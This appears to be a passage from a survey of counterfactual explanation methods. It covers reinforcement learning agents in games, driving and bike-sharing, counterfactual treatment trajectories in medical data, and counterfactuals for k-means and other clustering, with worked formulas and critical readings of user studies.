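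Both groups saw the same videos and a summary of their notes, so the gap between 90% and 47% is good evidence that the generated images helped. But the task was easier than a real inspection, because the participants knew that one agent was faulty and had only four possible faults to choose from. The researchers also set the faulty agent's generator to make more visible changes, which may have made the two agents easier to tell apart.

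### Translating between actions

Another weakness of the system, as Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) point out in *GANterfactual-RL*, is that its training never directly requires the finished image to make the agent choose the desired action. Their method builds on StarGAN, which translates images between several categories. Image translation can, for example, turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while keeping the background. Huber and colleagues sort game images into categories by the action the agent chooses, then translate an image from one category to another, such as from "left" to "right".

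Training a translator involves three aims. Its images should be hard to distinguish from real ones. A second network, which learns to predict the agent's action from an image, should assign them to the desired action. And translating an image to the new action and back again should restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The penalty for failing to restore it is the average of

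‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

where G(s, a′) is the translation of image s to action a′. The method needs only recorded images and the actions the agent chose, so it works on a black-box agent. However, the second network only imitates the agent, so an image that satisfies it may still fail with the agent itself.

The recordings also need preparation. Huber and colleagues made the agent take random actions 20% of the time to reach more varied states, then left out the images where it had acted randomly. They also removed duplicates and used the same number of images for each action. Without this preparation, validity for one Pacman agent fell from 59% to 45%.

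The table compares the share of valid counterfactuals with that of the earlier method.

| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Olson's method |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, rewarded for the normal score | 59% | 28% |
| Pacman, rewarded for eating power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Pacman, rewarded for surviving | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, faulty | 53% | 17% |

Space Invaders has six actions, so 17% is roughly what chance would give. Huber and colleagues suggest that Olson's images still helped people find the fault because the method is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged. The clue was a ship that never moved, which people could see whether or not the new image changed the agent's action. The earlier study therefore shows that the images helped people find an ignored object, but not that they correctly showed when the agent would act differently.

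The validity figures are also limited because the researchers tested each counterfactual by giving the agent four copies of a single image. These agents normally receive four successive images, from which they can detect movement, but identical copies show none.

*SAFE-RL* (2024), which is aimed at automated driving, uses a saliency map to mark the parts of an image that matter most to the agent's decision, and allows a generator to change only those parts.

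### Understanding what an agent is trying to do

The ship also stayed the same in Huber and colleagues' images for the faulty agent, but they did not test whether people would notice. They studied the harder question of whether counterfactual states help people understand the strategies of the three Pacman agents in the table, which all work properly.

For each agent, participants saw five important moments from its games and chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point for choosing the right object and no wrong one, up to a total of 3. One group saw only the original images. The other two groups could also move a slider that gradually turned each image into a counterfactual.

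| Group | Participants | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.8 |
| Olson's method | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

The GANterfactual-RL group scored significantly higher than both others, but still earned only a little over half the possible points. Part of the difference may have arisen because exclusions left this group with more attentive participants on average. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group and excluded those who never looked at the counterfactuals, gave nonsensical answers or finished unusually fast. This removed seven people from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the group without counterfactuals, which could not lose anyone for the first reason.

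Understanding the strategies better did not help people choose between the agents. The groups did about equally well when asked which agent they would want to play for them to score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues point out that choosing well also takes knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive one can earn more by eating blue ghosts, which are worth many points.

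The counterfactuals also did not make participants more satisfied. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.77 among people who saw only the original images and 3.20 among those who saw images from Olson's method. The GANterfactual-RL group was not more satisfied than either of these groups. Some participants complained about visual errors in the generated images.

### Searching the states the agent can reach

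Neither image method checks whether the agent could get from the original state to the new one. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) searches only states reachable from the present one, and can show the user the actions that lead there. It doesn't use the internals of the agent's network, but it needs a copy of the environment to try out actions.

RACCER looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest value of

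L = αR + βF + γS

R is the number of actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose all these actions itself. S is 1 minus the probability that the sequence ends in a state where the agent chooses the desired action. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts.

The second part keeps the explanation consistent with the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose an agent can open a door with a red or a blue key, and nearly always takes the blue one. Explaining that the agent would have gone to the door if it had already collected the red key would be misleading.

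In one of their test games, an agent on a grid must shoot a dragon. It can shoot only along a clear row or column, and trees and walls can block the way and grow back. Suppose one tree stands between the agent and the dragon, and the agent moves up instead of shooting. The table compares two states in which it would shoot. The probabilities are invented, the weights are equal, and R is given as a share of 20 actions.

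| Way to a state where the agent shoots | R | F | S | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop down the tree (1 action, which the agent chooses 10% of the time) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| Walk around it (3 actions, each with a probability of 80%) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

A generator that minimised the number of changed features would remove only the tree. RACCER chooses walking around it instead, because this agent rarely chops down trees. F also makes longer sequences less attractive because the probabilities multiply, so the formula penalises length twice. For example, five actions at 80% each have a combined probability of only 33%.

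To find good sequences, the program grows a tree of possible futures from the present state. At each point n, it follows the action a with the highest value of

Q(n, a) + C √(ln N(n) / N(n, a))

Q(n, a) is the average value of the states that the action has led to, N(n) is the number of visits to that point, and N(n, a) is the number of times the program has tried the action there. The second term is large for actions the program has rarely tried, and C sets the weight of this term. When the program reaches the edge of the tree, it adds the results of every available action and updates the values along the path. It replays each sequence ten times to estimate S. After 300 rounds, it discards states in which the agent does not choose the desired action and returns the remaining state with the lowest L.

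Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL on the dragon game and on Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid and may fail to move on icy squares. GANterfactual-RL always returned a counterfactual, but only 58% were valid in the dragon game and 46% on Frozen Lake. RACCER returned one in 75% and 81% of cases, and its final check ensured that all of them were valid, so it gave more valid counterfactuals in both games. When RACCER failed to return one, it was mostly for actions that a well-trained agent would never take in that situation. In the dragon game, 24% of GANterfactual-RL's states also broke the rules, for example by adding a tree where none could grow.

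The comparison favoured RACCER in some respects. GANterfactual-RL was designed for images, but these games use short lists of features. GANterfactual-RL also got the worst possible score for R, F and S whenever its counterfactual did not appear in a search of the agent's possible futures.

RACCER did worse at explaining an agent that had received only a tenth of the training. On Frozen Lake, it found counterfactuals in 44% of cases, down from 81%, and GANterfactual-RL's validity fell from 46% to 20%. A developer looking for faults is especially likely to need explanations of such an agent.

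In an online study with the dragon game, 63 people saw counterfactuals from RACCER and 58 saw counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL. After studying ten states for each of two agents, they predicted what the agent would do in ten new ones. The RACCER group was right 76% of the time and the other group 71%, a small but statistically significant difference. As in the Pacman study, people had trouble choosing the right agent for a purpose. When asked which agent would keep costs low and which would finish quickly, they were right 53% and 59% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Every participant saw explanations, so the study did not measure how much either method helped compared with having none.

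### Looking forward and looking back

The tree search looks for a state that the agent could still reach. Psychologists call this kind of explanation prefactual, as in "if your income rises, the bank will approve your next application". Strictly, a counterfactual concerns the past, as in "if your income had been higher, the bank would have approved your application". The same calculation can support both sentences for a classifier, but explaining an agent requires a different search for each.

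In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) describe a version of RACCER for each. RACCER-Advance also looks forward, but replaces the tree search with the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II, which treats R, F and S as separate objectives. RACCER-Rewind uses the same algorithm to search several steps back for different actions that would have led to another decision now. It changes past actions only to reach a different present state, and does not judge them by how well they would have turned out.

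### A test on bike-sharing

Gajcin and colleagues included all three versions and an adapted GANterfactual-RL in EARL, a software library for explaining agents. They compared the four methods on a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The agent sees 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each of five stations. At each step, it chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to and how many to move, up to ten. It loses 100 points for each bike that a customer wanted but could not get, and 0.01 for each bike it moves.

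The researchers took 100 of the 306 states that arose, choosing those where the best and worst actions differed most in value.

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER tree search | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with an explanation | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Training time | about 50,000 s | none | none | none |
| Time per explanation | under 0.001 s | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
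| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL needs about 14 hours of training before its first explanation, so its total time falls below that of the tree search only after about 260 explanations, and below that of RACCER-Advance after about 1,400. It would suit an operator who wants instant answers about an agent that rarely changes, because the generator would probably need retraining after a major update to the agent. The RACCER versions can start at once, but even 35 seconds is a long wait for someone questioning a surprising decision. They also require a simulator that the program can reset to any state.

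The 99% coverage is less impressive than it looks, because any different action counted as a success, even moving nine bikes instead of ten. In the earlier games, the state had to make the agent take one particular action, and RACCER failed to find one in about a fifth to a quarter of cases.

The plausibility check required only that no station held or lent more bikes than its capacity, and that no shortage exceeded that capacity. The RACCER versions passed automatically because their states come from the simulator. GANterfactual-RL's states passed 82% of the time, so an operator would have to filter its output even to remove impossible numbers of bikes.

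The total size of the changes was nearly the same for all four methods, but the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, while GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. Even 12 changes are a lot for a person to take in. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on people, so it is unknown whether an operator could use them to understand why the agent moved the bikes.

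## Explaining an agent by what other actions would have led to

After a self-driving car crashes, an investigator will want to know whether braking earlier would have prevented it. A counterfactual trajectory answers this by showing what would have happened if one or more of the agent's actions had been different. RACCER-Rewind also changes past actions, but it looks for a different decision by the agent rather than a different outcome.

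Rerunning a simulation from the moment before the crash, this time with the car braking, does not isolate the effect of braking, because the other drivers behave partly at random. A van that pulled out in the original run may stay in its lane in the new one, so if there is no crash, the reason may be the braking or the van. Averaging over many runs shows how well braking works in situations like this one, but not what it would have achieved on this occasion, because the crash is evidence about what the other drivers were doing, which the new runs ignore.

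### Keeping the luck of the episode

Suppose treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 80%. A doctor gives a patient treatment A, and it fails. This patient may be harder to treat than average, in which case B would have had less than an 80% chance of working. A fresh simulation of B would still succeed 80% of the time.

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) use a structural causal model to predict what other actions would have led to. They follow the same three steps as causal recourse, inferring the noise, changing the action and predicting the result with that noise. In a Gumbel-Max model, each possible outcome's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. Each random number is −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1,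 which makes every outcome occur with its correct probability.

With two outcomes, all that matters is the random number for success minus the one for failure. A succeeds if this difference is above log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and B succeeds if it is above log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Since A failed, the difference must have been below −0.41, as it is for 40% of patients. It is also below −1.39 for half of them, and B would have failed for those patients too. The probability that B would have worked is therefore

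(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

This result assumes monotonicity, which means that B would cure every patient whom A would cure. Of 100 patients, 60 would then recover with either treatment, 20 only with B and 20 with neither. Without this assumption, 40 might recover with either treatment, 40 only with B and 20 only with A. B would then have cured every patient for whom A failed, so the answer would be 100% instead of 50%.

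As in the earlier example of new jobs and debts, we can't tell the two cases apart by experiment, since a trial would give success rates of 60% and 80% in both. From the success rates alone, we can conclude only that the answer lies between 50% and 100%. The Gumbel-Max model gives the lowest value in that range.

With more than two outcomes, even simple models that agree on every probability can disagree about what another action would have led to. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, one action leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and another with probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The agent took the first action, and outcome 2 occurred. One model draws a number between 0 and 1 and gives each outcome a range as wide as its probability, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Since outcome 2 occurred, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, which under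 the other action leads to outcome 3. If the ranges are in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the same number leads to outcome 4.

Both models reproduce all the probabilities, but the first gives a strange answer, since the other action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Gumbel-Max models rule this out through a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome can change only to one whose probability has risen relative to that of the outcome that occurred. Here, the outcome would have been either 2 again or 4.

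*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives formulas for the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities compatible with monotonicity and counterfactual stability, which avoids choosing a single model. (A Markov decision process is the standard description of an agent's task, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance.) *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for errors in the ordinary probabilities. It searches for policies that change few actions and still reach a chosen average reward under every model within the bounds.

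### Reviewing a policy case by case

Oberst and Sontag designed their method to check a new treatment policy against the records of past patients. They tested it on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They removed blood glucose and diabetes from the records and trained a policy on what remained. This policy scored higher than the one used to treat the patients on two standard evaluation methods, but it did much worse in new simulations.

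The average over the counterfactual trajectories was just as misleading. The individual trajectories were more useful because they showed which records to examine. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. For one of them, all five counterfactual trajectories ended in a quick discharge after the policy stopped treatment. The full record showed that the patient's glucose had been dangerously low at the time, so a doctor who checked the record could have found the fault.

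### Changing at most k actions

Replacing a whole policy can change every action, which makes it hard to see which ones mattered. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best sequence that differs from the observed one in at most k actions. They use dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem first and reuses the answers. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest average reward obtainable from state s with r steps left and c changes still allowed. Then

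h(s, r, c) = max over a: R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the counterfactual probability at that step, given what really happened. If a is the action originally taken, c′ equals c. Otherwise c′ equals c − 1, and once c reaches 0, only the original actions remain available. The program works backwards from the last step.

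For example, suppose a patient is ill at the start of three successive weeks because treatment A failed in the first two. Each week that starts in good health is worth one point, and a patient who recovers stays well. In each of the first two weeks, treatment B would have worked with a probability of 0.5. If the program can change one treatment, using B in the second week gives 0.5 points on average. Using it in the first week gives 1 point on average, because a recovery then brings two good weeks. If the program can change two treatments, the best plan is to use B in the first week, and again in the second only if the patient is still ill, which gives 1.25 points on average.

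The result is therefore a policy rather than a fixed list of actions, because the best second change can depend on how the first would have turned out. The computing time is proportional to n²mTk, where n is the number of states, m the number of actions and T the number of steps.

The researchers applied the algorithm to a clinical trial on mild to moderate depression. The 73 patients had each attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The state was the severity of the patient's symptoms on a five-level scale, and the action was the theme the therapist chose from a list of 11. Changing up to three themes would have improved the average outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients.

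Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists had chosen almost as well as possible, but the data may have been too limited to reveal better choices. They estimated probabilities for up to 55 combinations of severity and theme from 73 patients. They also assumed that severity rarely changes by more than one level at a time, and ruled out combinations that no therapist had tried.

For one patient, the average improvement was 9.5%. Most of the suggested changes fell at three points in the therapy, the first being when the patient began to get worse after an earlier recovery. The algorithm recommended replacing some sessions on cognitive restructuring, which deals with negative thoughts, with behavioural activation, which encourages rewarding activities. A researcher who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very difficult when symptoms are severe. The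 patients' therapists did not see the explanations, and Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend a study that would show them to the therapists.

The same algorithm could explain a trained agent's results, since it needs only a model of the environment and the recorded states and actions. A small k is usually best for this. In artificial tests with a very random environment, the number of distinct explanations grew quickly with k, and so many would be hard to present.

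### Continuous states and doses

Blood pressure and many other medical measurements vary continuously. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) handles them with models in which each observed change corresponds to exactly one value of the noise. Suppose the model predicts a blood pressure of 70 after the dose a patient received, but the true reading is 64. If the noise is added to the prediction, it must have been −6. Adding the same noise to the predicted reading of 75 for another dose gives a counterfactual reading of exactly 69.

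The search is harder than before because the exact state depends on every earlier action, so the program cannot list all the states in advance. The researchers prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. They use A* search, which builds many sequences step by step. For each sequence, it adds the reward so far to an upper limit on the remaining reward, and it always extends the sequence with the highest total. The first sequence it completes is the best possible, because no other sequence could reach a higher total, even at its upper limit. To calculate the limits, the researchers assume that similar patients with the same treatment and the same luck develop similarly.

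They tested the method on the intensive care records of 15,992 patients with sepsis. Each record covered 10 to 20 four-hour periods, and the actions were 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Changing up to three actions would have improved the total organ failure score over the stay by a median of 5%. For 176 patients, about 1%, it would have improved the score by at least 15%. The researchers suggest that doctors look more closely at these cases. One patient would have done about 20% better with more fluids early on and these drugs in place of some of the later fluids.

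Their model gives each measurement its own noise variable. They prove that any two models of this kind that fit the data equally well also agree on every counterfactual. The data therefore determine the counterfactuals only if the true process is also of this kind. The method also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the patient's progress. This assumption fails if a doctor gave more fluids because a patient looked worse than the measurements suggested.

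In these methods, the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, allow actions of any size, such as an insulin dose. They train a new policy to maximise

G − λ Σ |a − a′| / (|a| + δ)

where G is the total reward, a is an original action, a′ is its replacement and λ sets the weight of the changes. The constant δ prevents division by zero. The user can also fix what happens in certain states, for example by requiring a dose of 0.03 units whenever the patient's glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

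The researchers tested the method on a diabetes simulator and on Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent lands a spacecraft. In Lunar Lander, the method found an alternative with a higher reward for 81% of the recorded segments, compared with 61% when they ran the original agent again. With three different strengths of gravity, the figures were 82% and 50%. Constraints could make the search much harder. The success rate fell to 31% when the researchers set both engine controls to zero at low sideways speeds.

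In the diabetes simulator, the method also found improvements more often than rerunning the original agent. When both found one, the new method gained more reward relative to the size of its changes in 67% of cases with one simulated patient and in 86% with three. The test sets had only 12 segments for Lunar Lander and 18 for diabetes.

This method has no causal model, so it does not hold fixed the random events of the recorded episode. Several attempts in a random environment can produce a better result by chance, so the original agent's 61% is an important comparison. The new policy can suggest better doses for similar situations, but it cannot show what a different dose would have done in the recorded hour.

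### Simulating a fresh future

The luck of the past episode is irrelevant for planning. A doctor treating a new patient should use the 80% success rate for B, even though B would have had only a 50% chance with the patient for whom A failed. Methods that simulate a new future are therefore suitable for showing what an agent expects to gain from its choice.

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, start from a question about an alternative route. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The program adds a bonus to the agent's estimated value of each action the user mentioned. The bonus fades as the agent moves away from its present state, so the agent gradually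 returns to its own policy. The program then simulates both routes and reports the consequences that occur on only one of them, such as entering the forest.

Most of the 82 people in a pilot survey preferred explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of a single action, and wanted plenty of information. But the survey measured only preferences, and the best next move on the grid was usually obvious without an explanation.

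*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, which uses video to show what would have happened if the agent had chosen a different action. COViz makes the agent take its second-best action once, then lets it follow its normal policy for seven steps. In the paper's highway simulation, a red rectangle shows where the car would have gone. COViz selects the moments where the agent's estimates of future reward at the end of the actual and alternative paths differ most.

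Two studies used three driving agents, trained to differ in how much they valued changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants watched four moments for each agent and judged which of two aims it valued more. Some also saw bars showing how much of the agent's expected reward came from each aim, a method known as reward decomposition. Each participant saw one kind of explanation in the first study and all three kinds in the second, a different one for each agent.

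| Explanation | Correct answers, first study (115 people) | Correct answers, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of the agent's own behaviour only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Practice may have helped in the second study, which always showed the combination last, but it cannot explain the similar result in the first. Even with both explanations, people got more than a third of the answers wrong. In the second study, 28 of the 49 people liked COViz best, and 26 liked the combination least.

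One weakness of COViz is that the agent can often undo a single forced action. When Amitai and colleagues chose moments where the agent's best action seemed much better than the alternative, the agent usually steered straight back, so the two paths looked almost identical. The researchers suggest forcing a longer sequence of actions.

Simulating alternatives can also show whether an agent's trajectory was good. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) used a new measure of importance to select one trajectory from Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed arm. Every alternative generated for that trajectory took longer to reach the goal. The trajectory selected with an older measure had some quicker alternatives, so it was a poor example of the agent's best behaviour.

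Comparisons also require people to keep two courses of action in mind. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared full descriptions of a policy with descriptions of how it differs from a familiar one. The full descriptions generally worked better when they were the same length as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer.

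### Asking in ordinary language

Engineers may find it more natural to ask for "more conservative" behaviour than to name a particular action. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use a large language model to turn such questions into simulations. The system can hold an action fixed for a period, alter the agent's general behaviour or replace its policy with another one. For a more cautious or more aggressive version, it calculates each new action as

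new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action)

Values of α below 1 make the changes more gradual, and values above 1 exaggerate them. If the agent raised a pump from 2 to 6 volts and kept it there, an α of 0.3 would give 3.2 volts at the first step and about 4.0 at the second.

If the user asks for a different policy, such as a controller that only switches a pump on or off, the language model writes code for it. A second copy of the model, with its own instructions, checks that the code does what the user asked. If the code does not, a third copy suggests corrections, for up to ten attempts.

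The researchers tested TalkToAgent on an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. The level in one tank had briefly moved away from its target before approaching it, so they asked what would have happened if the agent had done the opposite. In simulation, this fixed the problem in that tank but worsened it in another, making control worse overall. An engineer could learn from this why the agent had allowed the temporary error.

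The system chose the right type of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions when it used GPT-4.1 with a few examples in its instructions, and for 88.7% when it used the smallest model. The researchers did not test whether engineers understood the agent better afterwards.

### Finding a way to avoid a failure

If a simulator records its random events, a program can replay them exactly instead of inferring them. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) uses such replays to find alternative actions that would have prevented a failure. The actions must work under the original random events, which shows that they would have prevented that particular failure. *ACTER* also tests them under new random events to estimate whether they would work again, which is useful for planning.

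ACTER uses the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II to search for alternatives to the last few actions before the failure. The search favours small changes, few changed actions, changes close to the failure and sequences that work under many random conditions. Because it starts from an earlier state, it offers only alternatives that the agent could have carried out. For example, if a car could have avoided a crash by being in either neighbouring lane, but another vehicle blocked the left one, ACTER would suggest only a move to the right.

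In a highway simulation, the agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 episodes, and ACTER found ways to avoid 89% of the crashes. In a farming simulation, it found ways to save all 62 tomato plants that had died. The comparison methods selected one important past action and tried random replacements for it. The best of them found ways to avoid 53% of the crashes and save 92% of the plants. ACTER had an advantage because it could change several actions at once.

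When the random events were redrawn, ACTER's sequences avoided a crash 85% of the time on average. In the farming simulation, the reported success rate was 0% for ACTER and every other method that found a solution. ACTER's changes would therefore have saved those plants in the weather they had, but the results don't support using the same watering plan in another season.

ACTER needs a simulator that can repeat its random events. Without one, a model could learn to predict how a recorded episode would have changed under different actions. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) built such models in *Look Back* to help agents learn which rewards came from their actions and which from luck. These models were easier to learn than ordinary ones when the environment was harder to predict than the effects of the actions. The researchers used the models to train agents, not to explain what agents do.

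Gajcin and Dusparic also tested whether ACTER's explanations helped people learn from crashes. Sixty people studied ten crashes each. Half of them saw which earlier action to change and what to do instead, and the others saw only which action to change. They then had to diagnose nine new crashes without explanations. The first group identified the right action in 42.6% of cases and found a way to prevent the crash in 17.0%, compared with 42.2% and 18.5% for the second group. Seeing the alternative actions made no significant difference to performance, but people who had seen them rated their explanations as more useful and felt significantly more confident that they understood the agent.

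## Carrying the generators over to clustering

Suppose a bank groups its customers by how they spend and offers one group a cheaper travel card. A customer in another group might ask what would have put them in the group that got the offer. This is the same kind of question as the loan applicant's, but clustering has no approval or refusal, so someone has to choose the counterfactual's target group.

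Checking whether a counterfactual works can also be hard. A generator needs to try altered cases on a finished model, but many clustering algorithms assign groups only to the cases they have already processed. To place an altered case, the bank would have to run the algorithm again with that case included. This could merge groups or create new ones, and the explanation would then describe a different grouping. Generators therefore usually keep the groups fixed and use a separate rule to place new cases.

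This is easy with k-means, one of the most common clustering algorithms. It represents each group by its centroid, the average of its members. It assigns every case to the nearest centroid, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A new case belongs to the group with the nearest centroid.

Suppose the bank groups customers by their monthly spending on travel and on restaurants, both in tens of pounds and measured from group A's average. The centroids are (0, 0) for group A, (10, 0) for group B and (6, 4) for group C. A customer at (2, 1) is in group A and wants to know what would have put them in group B, which gets the travel card.

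### Giving BayCon a graded score

BayCon can search for an answer, but its yes-or-no output score would give every candidate outside group B a 0, however close it came. Spagnol and colleagues keep BayCon's search and replace this score with a graded one. For k-means, they use

S_y = 1 − (d − min) / (max − min)

where d is the candidate's distance from the target centroid, and min and max are the distances of the group's closest and farthest members. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

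If group B's members are between 1 and 9 units from its centroid, the customer starts with a score of 0.12. A candidate at (4, 1) scores 0.36, and this increase guides the search toward spending more on travel. But if the farthest member were only 6 units away, both points would score 0 and the search would again start without guidance. The score also doesn't depend on the other centroids. The points (5, 1) and (5, −1) both score 0.49, although (5, 1) is in group C, so a program still has to check which group a candidate belongs to.

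HDBSCAN, another clustering algorithm, looks for dense regions and leaves isolated cases unassigned. Its software can estimate the probability that a new case belongs to each existing cluster, and Spagnol and colleagues use this probability as the score.

They also designed a score that works with any clustering algorithm. A program selects 20% of each group's members, mostly typical ones but also some that the typical ones represent poorly. It then trains a classifier on them, using their groups as labels. The score is the classifier's probability for the target group.

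The researchers tested the scores on five datasets, one of which they clustered with both algorithms. For each combination of dataset and algorithm, they chose five cases from each of the two largest groups and searched three times for a way to move each case into the other group. The table shows the share of these 30 runs that found a counterfactual.

| Dataset and algorithm | Yes-or-no score | Score specific to the algorithm | Score for any algorithm |
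|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, k-means | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| Biodeg, k-means | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wine, k-means | 77% | 100% | 90% |
| Customer, HDBSCAN | 63% | 77% | 100% |
| Churn, HDBSCAN | 57% | 80% | 67% |
| Wine, HDBSCAN | 93% | 97% | 100% |

(The paper's text puts the gain on Diabetes at 33 percentage points, but an increase from 67% to 90% is 23.)

The graded scores never did worse than the yes-or-no score, and their counterfactuals were about as close to the original cases and changed about as few features. But each row covers only ten cases, so small differences mean little. The general score's gain on Churn, for example, comes from three extra successful runs. The effect on speed was mixed. On Customer, the general score cut the average time to the first counterfactual from 21 seconds to 4, but on Wine with HDBSCAN, the time to the best one rose from 3 seconds to 13.

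### Calculating the answer for k-means

A k-means counterfactual doesn't require a search. The boundary between two groups consists of all points equally far from both centroids, which form a straight line with two features and a flat surface with more. Vardakas, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering*, calculate the nearest point on it directly:

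x′ = x − [(x·v − c) / ‖v‖²] v,  with  v = m_s − m_t  and  c = (‖m_s‖² − ‖m_t‖²) / 2

Here m_s is the centroid of the customer's current group and m_t is the centroid of the target group. The dot product x·v is the sum of the products of matching features. For the customer, v is (−10, 0), c is −50 and x·v is −20. The fraction is therefore 30/100 = 0.3, and x′ is (2, 1) + (3, 0) = (5, 1). The advice would be to spend £30 more a month on travel.

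The calculation takes less than a millisecond and needs only the two centroids, not other customers' data. If some features cannot change, the program keeps them fixed and solves for the rest. On the Wine data, the average squared distance was 0.41, compared with 1.66 for Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method and 2.82 for DiCE. The lower distance is expected because the formula gives the exact minimum for the boundary between two groups.

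A point on the boundary is not typical of either group. Vardakas and colleagues clustered images of handwritten digits and moved a zero towards a group of mostly twos. The image on the boundary looked like a blend of both digits. They therefore let the user set a plausibility factor, ε, which moves the counterfactual further towards the target group. As ε increased, the image became a clear two.

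Karra, Vardakas and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models Based on Their Equivalence to Classification Models*, rewrite the same boundary as a linear classifier whose weights are the differences between the two centroids. Generators such as DiCE can then run on this classifier with other distances, such as L1.

### When a third group is in the way

Following the advice to spend £30 more on travel would not put the customer in group B. The point (5, 1) is 5.1 units from the centroids of A and B but only 3.2 from C's, so it belongs to group C. The formula fails here because it uses only two centroids.

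To be in group B, a customer must be at least as close to its centroid as to each of the others. This gives two conditions:

travel ≥ 5  and  travel − restaurants ≥ 6

The nearest point that meets both is (5, −1), the corner where all three groups meet. The customer would have to spend £30 more on travel and £20 less on restaurants. The straight-line distance is 3.6, compared with 3 for the invalid answer. A plausibility factor of 0.4 would also fix the problem here, but it would move the counterfactual to (7, 1), a distance of 5.

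The error arises only when someone names a target group. If the customer only wants to leave group A, the program can calculate the nearest point on A's boundary with each other group and keep the closest. No third group can lie between the customer and that point, because its boundary with A would then be closer.

Fawley and de Amorim (2026), in *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering*, correct the error with VoICE, which finds the nearest point in the whole target region instead of on one boundary. They compared its basic version with the two-centroid formula on ten datasets, choosing the target groups at random. VoICE's counterfactuals are valid by construction. The formula's were always valid on the three datasets with two groups, because there was no third group for them to land in. On the other seven datasets, between 68.8% and 85.9% of the formula's counterfactuals were valid,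 with an average of 76%.

The paper's overall figure of 80.6% is less informative because one dataset supplied 25.4 million of the 26.3 million comparisons. Where the formula failed, it understated the cost of reaching the target group by about 15% on average.

Vardakas and colleagues' experiments did not reveal the problem. To compare their method with DiCE and the prototype method, they used a classifier that distinguished only between the current group and the target group. In one example, they move iris flowers from a group of mostly *setosa* to one of mostly *virginica*, mainly by enlarging the petals. But a third species, *versicolor*, has petals of intermediate size, so flowers halfway between the two groups may well belong with it.

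Even the correct answer for the customer is fragile, because (5, −1) is equally far from all three centroids. The full version of VoICE shrinks the target region towards its centroid as far as possible without excluding any current member. If it could shrink group B's region by a tenth, the counterfactual would move to (5.5, −0.9), safely inside the group. VoICE also keeps every feature within its observed range.

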